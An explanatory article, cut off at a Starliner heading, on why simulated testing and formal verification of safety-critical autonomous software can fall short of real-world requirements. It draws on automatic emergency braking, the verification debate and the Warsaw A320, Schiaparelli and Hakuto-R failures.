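# Limits of Simulated Testing for Safety-Critical Autonomous Software

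## What is simulated testing, and what is it meant to show?

In simulated testing, engineers run software against computer models that replace some or all of its surroundings, sensors or hardware, and observe how it responds. They do this before or alongside running the software in the real world. Makers of cars, aircraft, spacecraft and medical devices all use simulated testing, largely because the events that worry them most are too dangerous to stage with people present.

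Simulated testing matters most for software that is both autonomous and safety-critical. Software is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of autonomy. They identify it by independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, little human intervention, and surroundings that are complex and hard to predict. A robot in an assembly plant may work for weeks without help, but engineers can predict what it will do because the factory controls everything it encounters. Leahy and colleagues call such a machine automated rather than autonomous.

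An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. The F-16 fighter carries software that takes the controls and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground. NASA's Perseverance lander picked its own landing spot on Mars in 2021 by comparing camera images with a stored map, because a radio command from Earth would have taken minutes to arrive. Automated insulin pumps read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the dose.

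### Automatic emergency braking: requirement and specification

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a convenient example because it automates much less than any of these. A human drives, while the system monitors the road ahead and brakes by itself when a collision is imminent.

People want automatic emergency braking (AEB) to keep the car from hitting any pedestrian. This is a requirement, a statement of what should be true in the world once the system is in use, with no reference to cameras or brakes. The idea comes from the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) recounts their view that every requirement constrains the environment, while a specification describes the machine that is to control it.

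A specification states how the software must respond to its inputs, in terms that a test or proof can check. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) built a simple AEB system in simulation. One version had to start braking proportionally when the pedestrian detector was 30 percent confident and brake fully above 85 percent. An engineer can check this rule by feeding in confidence values and reading the brake commands. But the rule refers only to the detector's confidence, not to whether a person is actually in the road.

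Regulators and industry bodies also write specifications, usually for the whole vehicle, and the same requirement can lead to very different specifications. In 2016, twenty manufacturers pledged to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their US cars and light trucks. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The coming federal rule, published in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR) as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is far stricter. It requires the car to avoid any contact with a pedestrian mannequin, at speeds up to 65 km/h (40 mph) in some tests.

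A car can meet the pledge but fail the federal standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the US standards, proposed in November 2026 to move the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

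### Domain assumptions, verification and validation

Software that meets its specification will meet its requirement only if certain claims about the world, called domain assumptions, are true. The federal test takes place on a dry, uniform, high-friction surface, and never in rain or fog. At 60 km/h on such a surface, a car needs about 14 metres to stop once its brakes act fully. On packed snow, with a friction coefficient around 0.3, it needs about 47 metres, so it would hit someone standing 30 metres ahead even if the software issued the specified command at the right moment.

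Bennaceur and colleagues write the relation as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that a system that meets the specification S should satisfy the requirement R, given the domain assumptions D. Engineers often leave D unwritten. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), an aviation case study covering 20 requirements, notes that developers make assumptions about physics or the environment without stating them, and that the requirements do not hold without those assumptions. Most of the researchers' effort went into eliciting properties, formalising them and writing down the physical assumptions, while the automated checking took the least time.

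Verification is checking that software meets its specification. For AEB, an engineer might verify that a confidence of 90 percent always produces full braking. Validation is checking that the specified system does what people need in its real setting. An engineer might test whether a car with that braking rule avoids hitting pedestrians on actual streets, including at night and when the pedestrian is a child. Usage varies, and Leahy and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets its "requirements", meaning statements precise enough to check.

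People also need the system not to cause harm itself. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that certification must establish both that a system does what people want and that it does not do what they don't want. Specifications tend to omit the unwanted behaviours because a human operator would find them too obvious to mention. The federal AEB standard includes two tests for unwanted braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying on the road, and in the other it passes between two stationary dummy cars. The system must not add a sharp burst of braking in either test. Truck drivers, whose vehicles the standard doesn't cover, have reported that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a curve set off emergency braking, according to Land Line's coverage of the *NHTSA* delay. The two tests for cars include neither of these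 triggers.

### A closed-loop test, step by step

Bennaceur and colleagues tested their AEB system in CARLA, a driving simulator, using an off-the-shelf image-recognition network to detect pedestrians.

1. The engineer sets the scenario. A scenario is a described course of events, with the road, the weather, the other actors and their movements. In these experiments an adult or a child crossed the road from the left or the right, near or far, in bright or dull clothing, in clear air or fog.
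2. Sensor models produce the inputs. The simulator draws the picture that a camera on the car would record at that instant.
3. The software acts. The detector searches the picture for a pedestrian and outputs a confidence level, and the braking controller either brakes or does nothing.
4. The models update. A vehicle model works out how the brake command changes the car's speed, the pedestrian takes another step, and the clock moves on by a fraction of a second. The simulator then draws a new picture, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scenario ends.
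5. The engineer applies a pass criterion. Here a collision, late braking or needless braking counted as a failure.

The loop is closed because the software's actions affect what it senses next. If the car brakes early, the next images the software receives show a pedestrian farther away than she would otherwise have been.

The detector picked out adults fairly reliably once the weather and clothing contrast were fixed, but it initially failed, consistently, to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The baseline collision rate with children was 100 percent. The braking logic was not at fault, since it never received a confident detection. The experiments were small, with 5 to 25 runs in most configurations, and used a deliberately simplified system, but they located a specific weakness that an overall accuracy score might have hidden.

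"No contact" is an unusually clear criterion for passing a test. Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at the car-parts maker Bosch, points out in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that engineers struggle to define pass and fail for many of an automated vehicle's tests because no detailed specification covers what the vehicle should do under all possible conditions.

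### Kinds of test

Engineers usually name a test set-up after the real component in the loop. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual driving software runs against a modelled vehicle in a modelled world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the computer that will go in the car. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a system by the chipmaker Nvidia that uses two servers. One simulates the world and sends sensor data to the other, which holds the vehicle computer. That computer runs the same software as a real car and returns steering and braking commands to the simulator.

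Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a complete car. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes how the simulator generates traffic and passes it to the car's sensors or software through an interface, and the car physically steers, accelerates and brakes in response. The car can run on rollers, as it did in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024). That paper rates this method the most realistic of its three for vehicle response, but also the slowest and most expensive, because it needs a physical car, a lot of space and safety precautions, and cannot run faster than real time.

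In replay, by contrast, engineers feed the software sensor data from an earlier drive and compare its outputs with what they expected. The software can't alter the recording, so the test is open-loop. If the human driver braked for a pedestrian, software that would have braked a second too late still receives images of a car slowing down in time. Replay is therefore a good test of whether a detector recognises real pedestrians, but not of whether the car would have stopped. Both kinds of testing are common enough that ISO (2026), the international standards body, has published criteria for assessing virtual test environments in open-loop and closed-loop use.

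On a test track, the car and the road surface are real but the events are staged. In one of the federal automatic emergency braking (AEB) tests, a mannequin starts 4 metres to the right of the car's path and crosses at walking pace while the car approaches at between 10 and 60 km/h. The eCFR text calls for the child-sized mannequin in only one scenario, where it crosses from behind two stationary cars in daylight. In a road test, nobody stages the events or controls what the car will meet.

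| Kind of test | What is real | What is modelled or staged | Do the software's actions change what it senses next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Software, sensor data | Nothing, but the events cannot change | No |
| Software-in-the-loop | Software | Vehicle, sensors, surroundings | Yes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software, onboard computer or other equipment | Vehicle motion, surroundings, usually sensor data | Usually |
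| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software, whole vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings | Yes |
| Track test | Software, vehicle, road surface | Other road users, course of events | Yes |
| Road test | Everything | Nothing | Yes |

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that these labels do not settle which components are real and which are simulated. They use "model-in-the-loop" for a test in which both the driving logic and the environment are computational models. In the study with the car on rollers, the same term meant an open-loop test in which a simulated car followed a fixed path while its camera images went to a perception model. A reader of a test report is better off checking which parts were real than relying on the label.

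### Why developers simulate

The most obvious reason to test in simulation is danger. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant to respond when a child runs out from between parked cars, but engineers can't test that with a real child. Simulation can also cover rare conditions. A test driver might wait years for a particular combination of fog, glare and a fallen load, while an engineer can write it into a scenario in an afternoon. Burton also cites control and repeatability. After a failure on the road, it may be impossible to establish what state the system was in, whereas engineers can stop a simulated run, inspect it and start it again with one condition changed. Simulated runs are also cheaper, and many can proceed in parallel, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note.

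Developers revise their software constantly, and each revision can break something that used to work. Bennaceur and colleagues saw this when they swapped in a larger, more accurate detector. It missed fewer pedestrians, but the car braked unnecessarily more often and still braked too late at short distances. They attribute the late braking to the larger network's slower processing, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the added 1.6 milliseconds, so something else in the set-up may have contributed. Retraining the original detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians worked much better and, in clear weather, eliminated collisions in the scenarios that had failed before. Rerunning the same scenarios after each change is routine in a simulator. On the road, Burton writes, every change to the function or its environment would mean restarting the mileage count,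 which is already impractically long.

Physical tests are still necessary. Burton considers simulation best suited to rare or dangerous cases that engineers already know about, and real driving better at exposing frequent problems and those that emerge only when all the components work together. A simulated result also applies to the real car only to the extent that the models resemble reality. The difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one is called the reality gap.

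### What the results are for

Whether a failed test counts against a system depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic for which its makers designed it. Bennaceur and colleagues treated missed children in 50 percent fog as genuine failures, because a car might plausibly drive in such fog, and treated extreme fog as a sign that they had set the limits too loosely. The ODD matters more for an ADS than for AEB, since there may be no driver to intervene. A driver-assistance regulation on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, describes an ADS as able to manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further input.

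Developers may gather their results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. New United Nations rules on automated driving emphasise this approach, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Certification, in the broad sense, is any formal decision that a system may enter service. In some places an authority makes that decision by approving a vehicle type, while in the United States carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

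Whoever decides has to settle two questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. The first is whether the software meets its specification. For automatic emergency braking, this means whether the brakes came on when the rule required them. The second is whether the specification is right for the situation. A rule to brake fully at every confident detection works well on a dry street with an empty road behind, but it may work badly on ice with a lorry close behind, or when the detected pedestrian is a photograph on the back of a bus.

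## What does meeting a specification prove?

Proving that a program meets its specification shows that any machine obeying the program will behave as the specification describes. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that this is much weaker than showing that the machine will do what people intended. He wrote the paper for a physicians' conference on accidental nuclear war, when the United States was planning a missile-defence system estimated to need ten million lines of code. His main argument applies to programs of any size, and to simulated tests as well as proofs.

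### Program, model and world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to Earth. The people who met to assess the threat thought a massive attack very unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York and the system had only recently gone into service. Nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith, who relies on newspaper reports from that December, argues that the program did not fail in terms of its underlying model, which the designers had built without including the moon.

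A model in this sense is the simplified picture of the world that designers use to write a program. The program relies on this picture, but its actions take effect in the real world. A model has to leave things out, or nobody could work with it. For example, some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal. Their designers have in effect assumed that every vehicle contains plenty of metal, so the lights often miss bicycles.

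Smith therefore separates the relationship between the program and the model from the relationship between the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program or description corresponds to a model. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how a model corresponds to the world, and that this was where systems so often failed.

A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification. Since designers write both in terms of the same model, anything missing from the model is likely to be missing from both. Smith shows how easily this happens even in arithmetic. Suppose a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and writes this specification: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, because 1 × 14 = 14, but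 she wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself and forgot to include that in the specification. If she adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 will still meet the specification.

Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" when a program is proved to meet its specification, because the proof establishes only that two formal descriptions agree. He still thought such proofs were useful, because programmers have to spell out the model in detail to write one and find many errors as they do.

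Engineers who can't try a system in its real setting may simulate the setting instead. Smith thought this didn't solve the problem, because simulations "don't test the relationship between the model and world". Suppose the designers at Thule had tested their software against simulated radar signals. They would have simulated missiles, and perhaps aircraft and meteors, and the software might have classified every one correctly, but the test would have included the moon only if someone had thought to add it.

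### Writing the assumptions down

Zave and Jackson's distinction between requirements and specifications gives engineers a practical way to handle the same problem, through the relation D, S ⊨ R. (Some writers use W, for "world", in place of D.) For a station like Thule, the requirement, the specification and the domain assumption might read:

- **R:** The station raises the alarm when missiles are on their way, and at no other time.
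- **S:** The software raises the alarm when the radar signals match a certain pattern.
- **D:** Approaching missiles produce that pattern, and nothing else does.

If the assumptions about the environment (D) are true and the software meets its specification (S), the system requirement (R) must also hold. But verification deals only with S, so proofs about the software and passed tests against S cannot make D true. When D is false, R may still hold by luck, but engineers no longer have an argument for it.

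The formula also turns Smith's general worry about models into specific claims that someone can check. An engineer who has to sign a statement that only a missile produces the pattern has a reason to ask what else reflects radar. But D contains only the assumptions somebody noticed, so nobody is asked to sign off on the rest.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (about 133 km/h) and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's braking logic worked as designed, but for nine seconds it kept the crew from using two of the main ways to slow the plane.

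An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, while reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight could be disastrous, so the software keeps both locked until signals indicate that the aircraft has landed. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the spoilers extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears are turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.

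The requirement was roughly that these devices should work whenever the aircraft was on the runway and never in the air. The software could not directly sense whether the aircraft was on the runway, so its designers relied on the domain assumption that an aircraft on the runway will have weight on both main gears or fast-turning wheels on both.

The flight recorders yielded this sequence:

| Seconds after first contact | Distance past start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
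|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear touches down and the locks release |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
| about 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full power |
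| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The left shock absorber stayed uncompressed because the aircraft landed fast while banked to the right. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, so the pilot added about 20 knots to his approach speed, the most Lufthansa's manual allowed in such conditions. He banked to counter a crosswind, and the right gear touched first. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the load on the left gear became large enough to compress the shock absorber only after the aircraft had slowed. The domain assumption held for an ordinary landing but failed for a combination of speed and bank that pilots use in bad weather, when they are likely to need full braking.

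Heavy rain had left water on the runway, which the commission linked to aquaplaning, in which tyres ride up on a film of water and lose their grip. It did not blame the water for the missing signal from the left shock absorber. Aquaplaning probably began early in the landing roll and weakened the braking once it started. Worn tread on three tyres may have made the aquaplaning worse. The wheel brakes are harder to explain because the report gives two different conditions for them. One is a wheel speed of 72 knots, and the other is 80 percent of a reference speed that the braking computer calculates.

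The delay used 755 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. At first contact, the aircraft had about 2,030 metres left and would have needed roughly 1,800 to 2,000 metres to stop if it had slowed at the rate it later achieved. Earlier braking might have kept it on the runway, but the margin was small and aquaplaning could have eliminated it.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and the crew did not react to cockpit displays that showed it. They continued the landing when they could still have climbed away. The commission added that design features of the aircraft had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and that the manual did not state how much extra runway a faster landing would need. The crew had no way to override the locks on the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, and the commission recommended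 that Airbus look into providing one.

The accident is therefore poor evidence that software caused the deaths, but much better evidence that software on an aircraft in good working order can meet its specification while the requirement behind it goes unmet.

### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Smith's paper appeared during a long dispute over whether program verification could work at all. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) had argued that mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it, found other proofs and used the result, rather than because someone has derived it step by step. It predicted that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, and concluded that verifications could never earn the same confidence.

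De Millo and colleagues were wrong on one point. They predicted that a verifying program would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real system. By 2023, enough verified systems were in use for Huang, Ebersold and colleagues to study them in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, although people still disagreed considerably about how practical the method was. Software now checks many proofs that no person would want to read.

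"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also makes two arguments that don't depend on who reads the proof. First, people's needs start out informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no formal method can check that translation. Second, a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derive the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it in light of the specification or change the specification in light of the program. The same could happen in simulated testing if a developer adjusts the software and the pass criteria together until every scenario passes.

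In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further and claimed that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program running on a computer causes physical events, and no chain of deductions can guarantee that a chip will work as its designers intended. The article infuriated many computer scientists, and some accused the journal's editor of irresponsibility for printing it. In an online exchange two years later, Fetzer rejected the claim that a proof gives an absolute guarantee of performance but accepted that it gives relative and inconclusive evidence. Once he had made that distinction, he and Martin found little to disagree about (Fetzer and Martin, 1990).

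The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replied that Fetzer's objection applies to all applied mathematics, and he saw no reason to single out program verification. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and the result holds for the real bridge as far as the model fits it. Models of computers fit unusually well, since people designed the machines and understand how they work.

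In his reply to Fetzer, Barwise largely agreed with Smith. He distinguished a correct program, which carries out the intended algorithm, from a correct computer system, which carries out the intended task in the world. Proving a system correct requires a reliable model of the environment and the users as well as of the computer. He thought modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs, wishes and abilities. He wrote that many apparent bugs in released software come from situations the designers did not anticipate.

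In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Peter Ladkin argues that Smith's conclusion follows only if every specification depends on a simplified model of the world, like a scale-model aircraft in a wind tunnel, and that some specifications do not. For example, if a program has to find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, mathematics determines what it should return, so no model of anything else is needed. Hardware failure need not invalidate the proof either. An engineer can prove the statement "either the hardware has failed or the program meets condition P", and if P then turns out false, she knows to call a hardware technician.

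Ladkin is right that Smith's argument does not apply to some systems, but he says it may apply to others, including missile-warning systems and devices that dispense drugs to patients. The designers of an insulin pump, for example, have to represent how a patient's body responds to insulin. An automated car likewise depends on how other drivers behave and how tyres grip. Ladkin's exceptions therefore cover little of the software that most needs testing in simulation.

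In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) later gave a much shorter reply to Fetzer's claim that verifying a program is impossible. A specification can be logically equivalent to "true", in which case every program meets it and the proof takes one line. This refutes the claim in its most sweeping form, but it also shows how little a specification may require, since even the software of a car that never brakes would meet this one.

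In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle traces the dispute to two meanings of the word "program". He calls the mathematical object the program and what runs on a machine the code. People can prove theorems about programs in this sense, but code depends on memory, wiring and other physical conditions. Hähnle thinks Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code but wrongly concluded that nobody can verify programs. He considers the gap between programs and code small in practice, because the tools that turn one into the other rarely introduce errors.

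Hähnle found a more serious gap in the choice of what to prove. His example is a Java procedure that adds 1 to a whole number. Java stores such a number in 32 bits, so adding 1 to the largest possible value, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648. Most verification tools let the user reason with ordinary unlimited numbers instead, because the proofs are easier. The result is then sound only if the numbers never grow too large in use, which depends on the application and can't be determined from the program text. Hähnle concludes that a proof always needs an "application context", and that people choose this context for economic, social or political reasons as well as technical ones.

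By the end of the dispute, few people were defending an absolute guarantee. Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that programmers normally assume that the compiler and operating system work, and that people who verify a secure system usually assume that nobody can break its encryption. He writes that someone needs to attend to each assumption, but not necessarily by proving it. The dispute left open how often these assumptions cause trouble.

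### Where verified software fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that already had machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers work together and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The researchers found the bugs by reviewing and testing the code. Some of the bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

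Researchers who studied formally verified distributed systems spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. They did find errors in the specifications, in the auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. José Miguel Faria (2017) quoted these findings in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, for instance on whether the system carries out a request at most once.

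So the proofs held as claimed, and the failures came from their assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues also found that unverified systems, by contrast, had known protocol bugs. Derek Jones (2017), replying to Faria, objected that this comparison was too easy. He wanted to know which technique yields the most reliable software for a given effort, which a comparison with unverified systems can't show. The study also covered only three systems. Still, these systems interacted mostly with other software, for which engineers have manuals and source code. Experts who make wrong assumptions about an operating system are unlikely to make better ones about pedestrians.

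A published specification doesn't prevent mistakes in the code that implements it. Raft, a widely used method for keeping copies of data consistent across several computers, has a formal specification. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) describes bugs in software built on Raft and attributes them to the difficulty of turning a specification into working code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It nevertheless expects that programmers who started without a formal specification would produce far more bugs.

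Accident research supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is looser. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher at MIT, has argued for decades that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements and very few from coding errors. By "requirements" she means mainly the written demands on the software, which Zave and Jackson would call its specification. Her evidence is mostly detailed studies of individual accidents.

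In 1993, Robyn Lutz analysed 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. The errors came from only two projects, and none caused an accident. The accident studies also have a selection effect. Testing against a specification removes coding errors more readily than errors in the specification itself, so we would expect specification errors to dominate the remaining failures. This is a reason to believe Leveson's claim about accidents, but it does not mean that coding errors are rare or harmless before testing.

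### What a calibrated simulator adds

Smith's claim that simulation tests only the program against the model is true of a simulated run by itself. The result would be the same if the real road were twice as slippery. But engineers can compare a simulator with reality before they rely on it. They can measure a real car's stopping distances from various speeds, on wet and dry surfaces, and correct the simulator until its distances match.

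Barwise thought that people usually justify their trust in a model by using it to predict facts and checking the predictions. Ladkin similarly noted that engineers can learn about a full-sized aircraft by testing a one-tenth-scale model in a wind tunnel because they already know that air flows over the two in similar ways. He added that nobody could call something a model of an aircraft without some independent knowledge of aircraft to compare it with. People who can make that comparison have at least some access to the relationship between a model and the world, which Smith thought was beyond the reach of theory.

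A little probability shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Let M be the statement that the simulator matches reality in every respect that matters for a given scenario. The probability that the real system fails in that scenario is then

P(failure) = P(failure | M) × P(M) + P(failure | not M) × P(not M).

Successful simulated runs reduce the risk that the software will fail even if the simulator is right. They do not reduce the risk that it will fail because the simulator is wrong, which only measurements of the world can reduce. Suppose engineers think there is a 5 percent chance that their tyre model is seriously wrong about wet leaves, and expect the car to fail half the time if it is. The risk of failure from this error is then 2.5 percent. Ten million successful simulated runs would not change that figure, but a day of braking tests on wet leaves could cut it sharply.

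So a calibrated simulator does provide evidence about the world, and Smith's claim is too strong if it means that simulated tests provide none. The evidence is only as good as the calibration, which may not extend to conditions that nobody measured. Experiments that run the same test in simulation and in the real world can show how large the mismatch is in practice.

The Warsaw landing suggests a further use of simulation that Smith did not consider. A simulator often represents more of the world than the specification does, so it can expose a false domain assumption. The braking logic referred only to shock absorbers and wheel speeds. A landing simulator would also need to represent weight, lift and bank, which kept the left shock absorber from compressing. After the accident, the French manufacturer Aérospatiale confirmed by analysis that the aircraft had to slow to about 136 knots of airspeed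 before its weight could compress both shock absorbers. Engineers could in principle have made the same calculation before the aircraft entered service, if someone had chosen to simulate a fast, banked landing and checked when the spoilers came out.

Better calibration would not have helped in the same way at Thule. Engineers could have matched a radar simulator to thousands of measured signals from aircraft and test missiles, and every comparison might have come out well. But a simulator can reveal only the consequences of what its builders included, even if they had not worked out those consequences themselves. To discover that the radar would detect the moon, the engineers would have had to run the real radar as the moon rose.

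## How has software failed after passing its simulated tests?

Two landers, a space capsule and an airliner show four ways software can pass simulated tests and then fail in use. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars in 2016 because the simulator left out one way that parachutes move. The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in 2023 after changing the landing site late in development. Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station in 2019 because of a clock error that a longer test run would have exposed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing overestimated how reliably pilots would respond to a malfunction.

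Starliner's software contained coding errors. In the other three cases, the software behaved more or less as its designers had specified, like the braking logic at Warsaw.

### Schiaparelli: a phenomenon missing from the model

Schiaparelli had to land without help from Earth. Its software estimated the lander's orientation by adding up rotation rates from a motion sensor, then combined that estimate with radar distances to calculate altitude. Below a certain altitude, the software was supposed to release the parachute and fire braking thrusters until the lander was about 2 metres above the ground.

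*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of ESA's inquiry report, describes an end-to-end simulator that was the only way to check the whole landing in advance. It combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and thrusters. Engineers ran it many times with randomly varied conditions (Monte Carlo simulation) and used the spread of results to set safety margins. They also had a test bench with real electronics, but the bench could not make the motion sensor register movement, so the real sensor was never tested in a closed loop.

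Neither set-up included the disturbances that occur when a parachute inflates at about twice the speed of sound. The canopy's open area grows and shrinks rapidly, and the force on the lander varies with it. The inquiry concluded that this effect alone could explain why Schiaparelli rotated faster than its sensor could measure.

The engineers had also misunderstood how the sensor behaved when rotation exceeded its range. It raised a warning flag, which they believed would clear after 15 milliseconds, but the flag lasted much longer. Nobody had measured its duration when accepting the sensor or tested it afterwards. The main contractor had written the sensor's mathematical model, but the investigators thought the supplier should have written it.

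On 19 October 2016, the Schiaparelli Mars lander's parachute opened on time and the lander began to swing. It rotated faster than its sensor could measure, which raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed a constant rotation at the highest rate the sensor could report, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, nearly upside down. At 150 degrees per second, a flag lasting 15 milliseconds would have added an error of only about 2 degrees.

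The software then used the cosine of the estimated tilt to convert radar distances into altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km straight down would become an altitude of −3.9 km. An onboard check detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. But the designers had expected any disagreement to come from the radar, and they knew the lander could not land without it, so after five seconds the software accepted the radar data and kept the faulty orientation.

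The negative altitude estimate met the conditions for the final descent, so the software released the parachute and started the thrusters. It was supposed to shut them down once the lander's energy, calculated from speed and altitude, fell below a threshold, and the large negative altitude put the energy below that threshold immediately. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

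Tolker-Nielsen reports that the software performed as expected. It even reproduced a sign error from an incomplete specification, but later tests showed that the error made no difference to the crash.

The inquiry made 16 recommendations, including a better parachute model and onboard checks that reject impossible values, such as a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. It also recommended supplementing random simulation with worst-case analysis. Simulations before the flight had produced some rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, but nobody had examined what would happen if the worst conditions coincided.

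### Hakuto-R: an assumption that lapsed after testing

Hakuto-R's software kept a running estimate of the lander's altitude and compared it with measurements from an altimeter. If a measurement differed too much from the estimate, the software was designed to treat it as a sensor fault and ignore it. The designers added this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed.

In its own analysis, ispace (2023) reported that its numerous landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route to the landing site. The company had moved the site to the floor of the Atlas crater, and the new route crossed the crater's rim, where the ground drops by about 3 km.

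SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* dates the decision to February 2021, but Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* places the change several months before the December 2022 launch. The company's wording, "after critical design review completed in February 2021", fits either date. In both accounts, the design had already gone through its main review.

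As ispace's lander passed over a crater rim in April 2023, its laser rangefinder correctly measured a jump in altitude of about 3 km, as Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129*. The software rejected the reading and ignored the rangefinder from then on. It slowed the lander to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and calculated an altitude of zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and, ispace believes, fell to the surface.

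The filter relied on the assumption that a large, sudden disagreement means a broken altimeter. That is reasonable over fairly level ground, but a working altimeter should report a sudden change at a crater rim. The company has not said which simulations it ran before and after the change of site, so it may have relied on results for the old route or simulated the new route with poor terrain data. It promised to revise the software and widen the range of landing simulations for its next two missions.

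### Starliner: a test never run end to end

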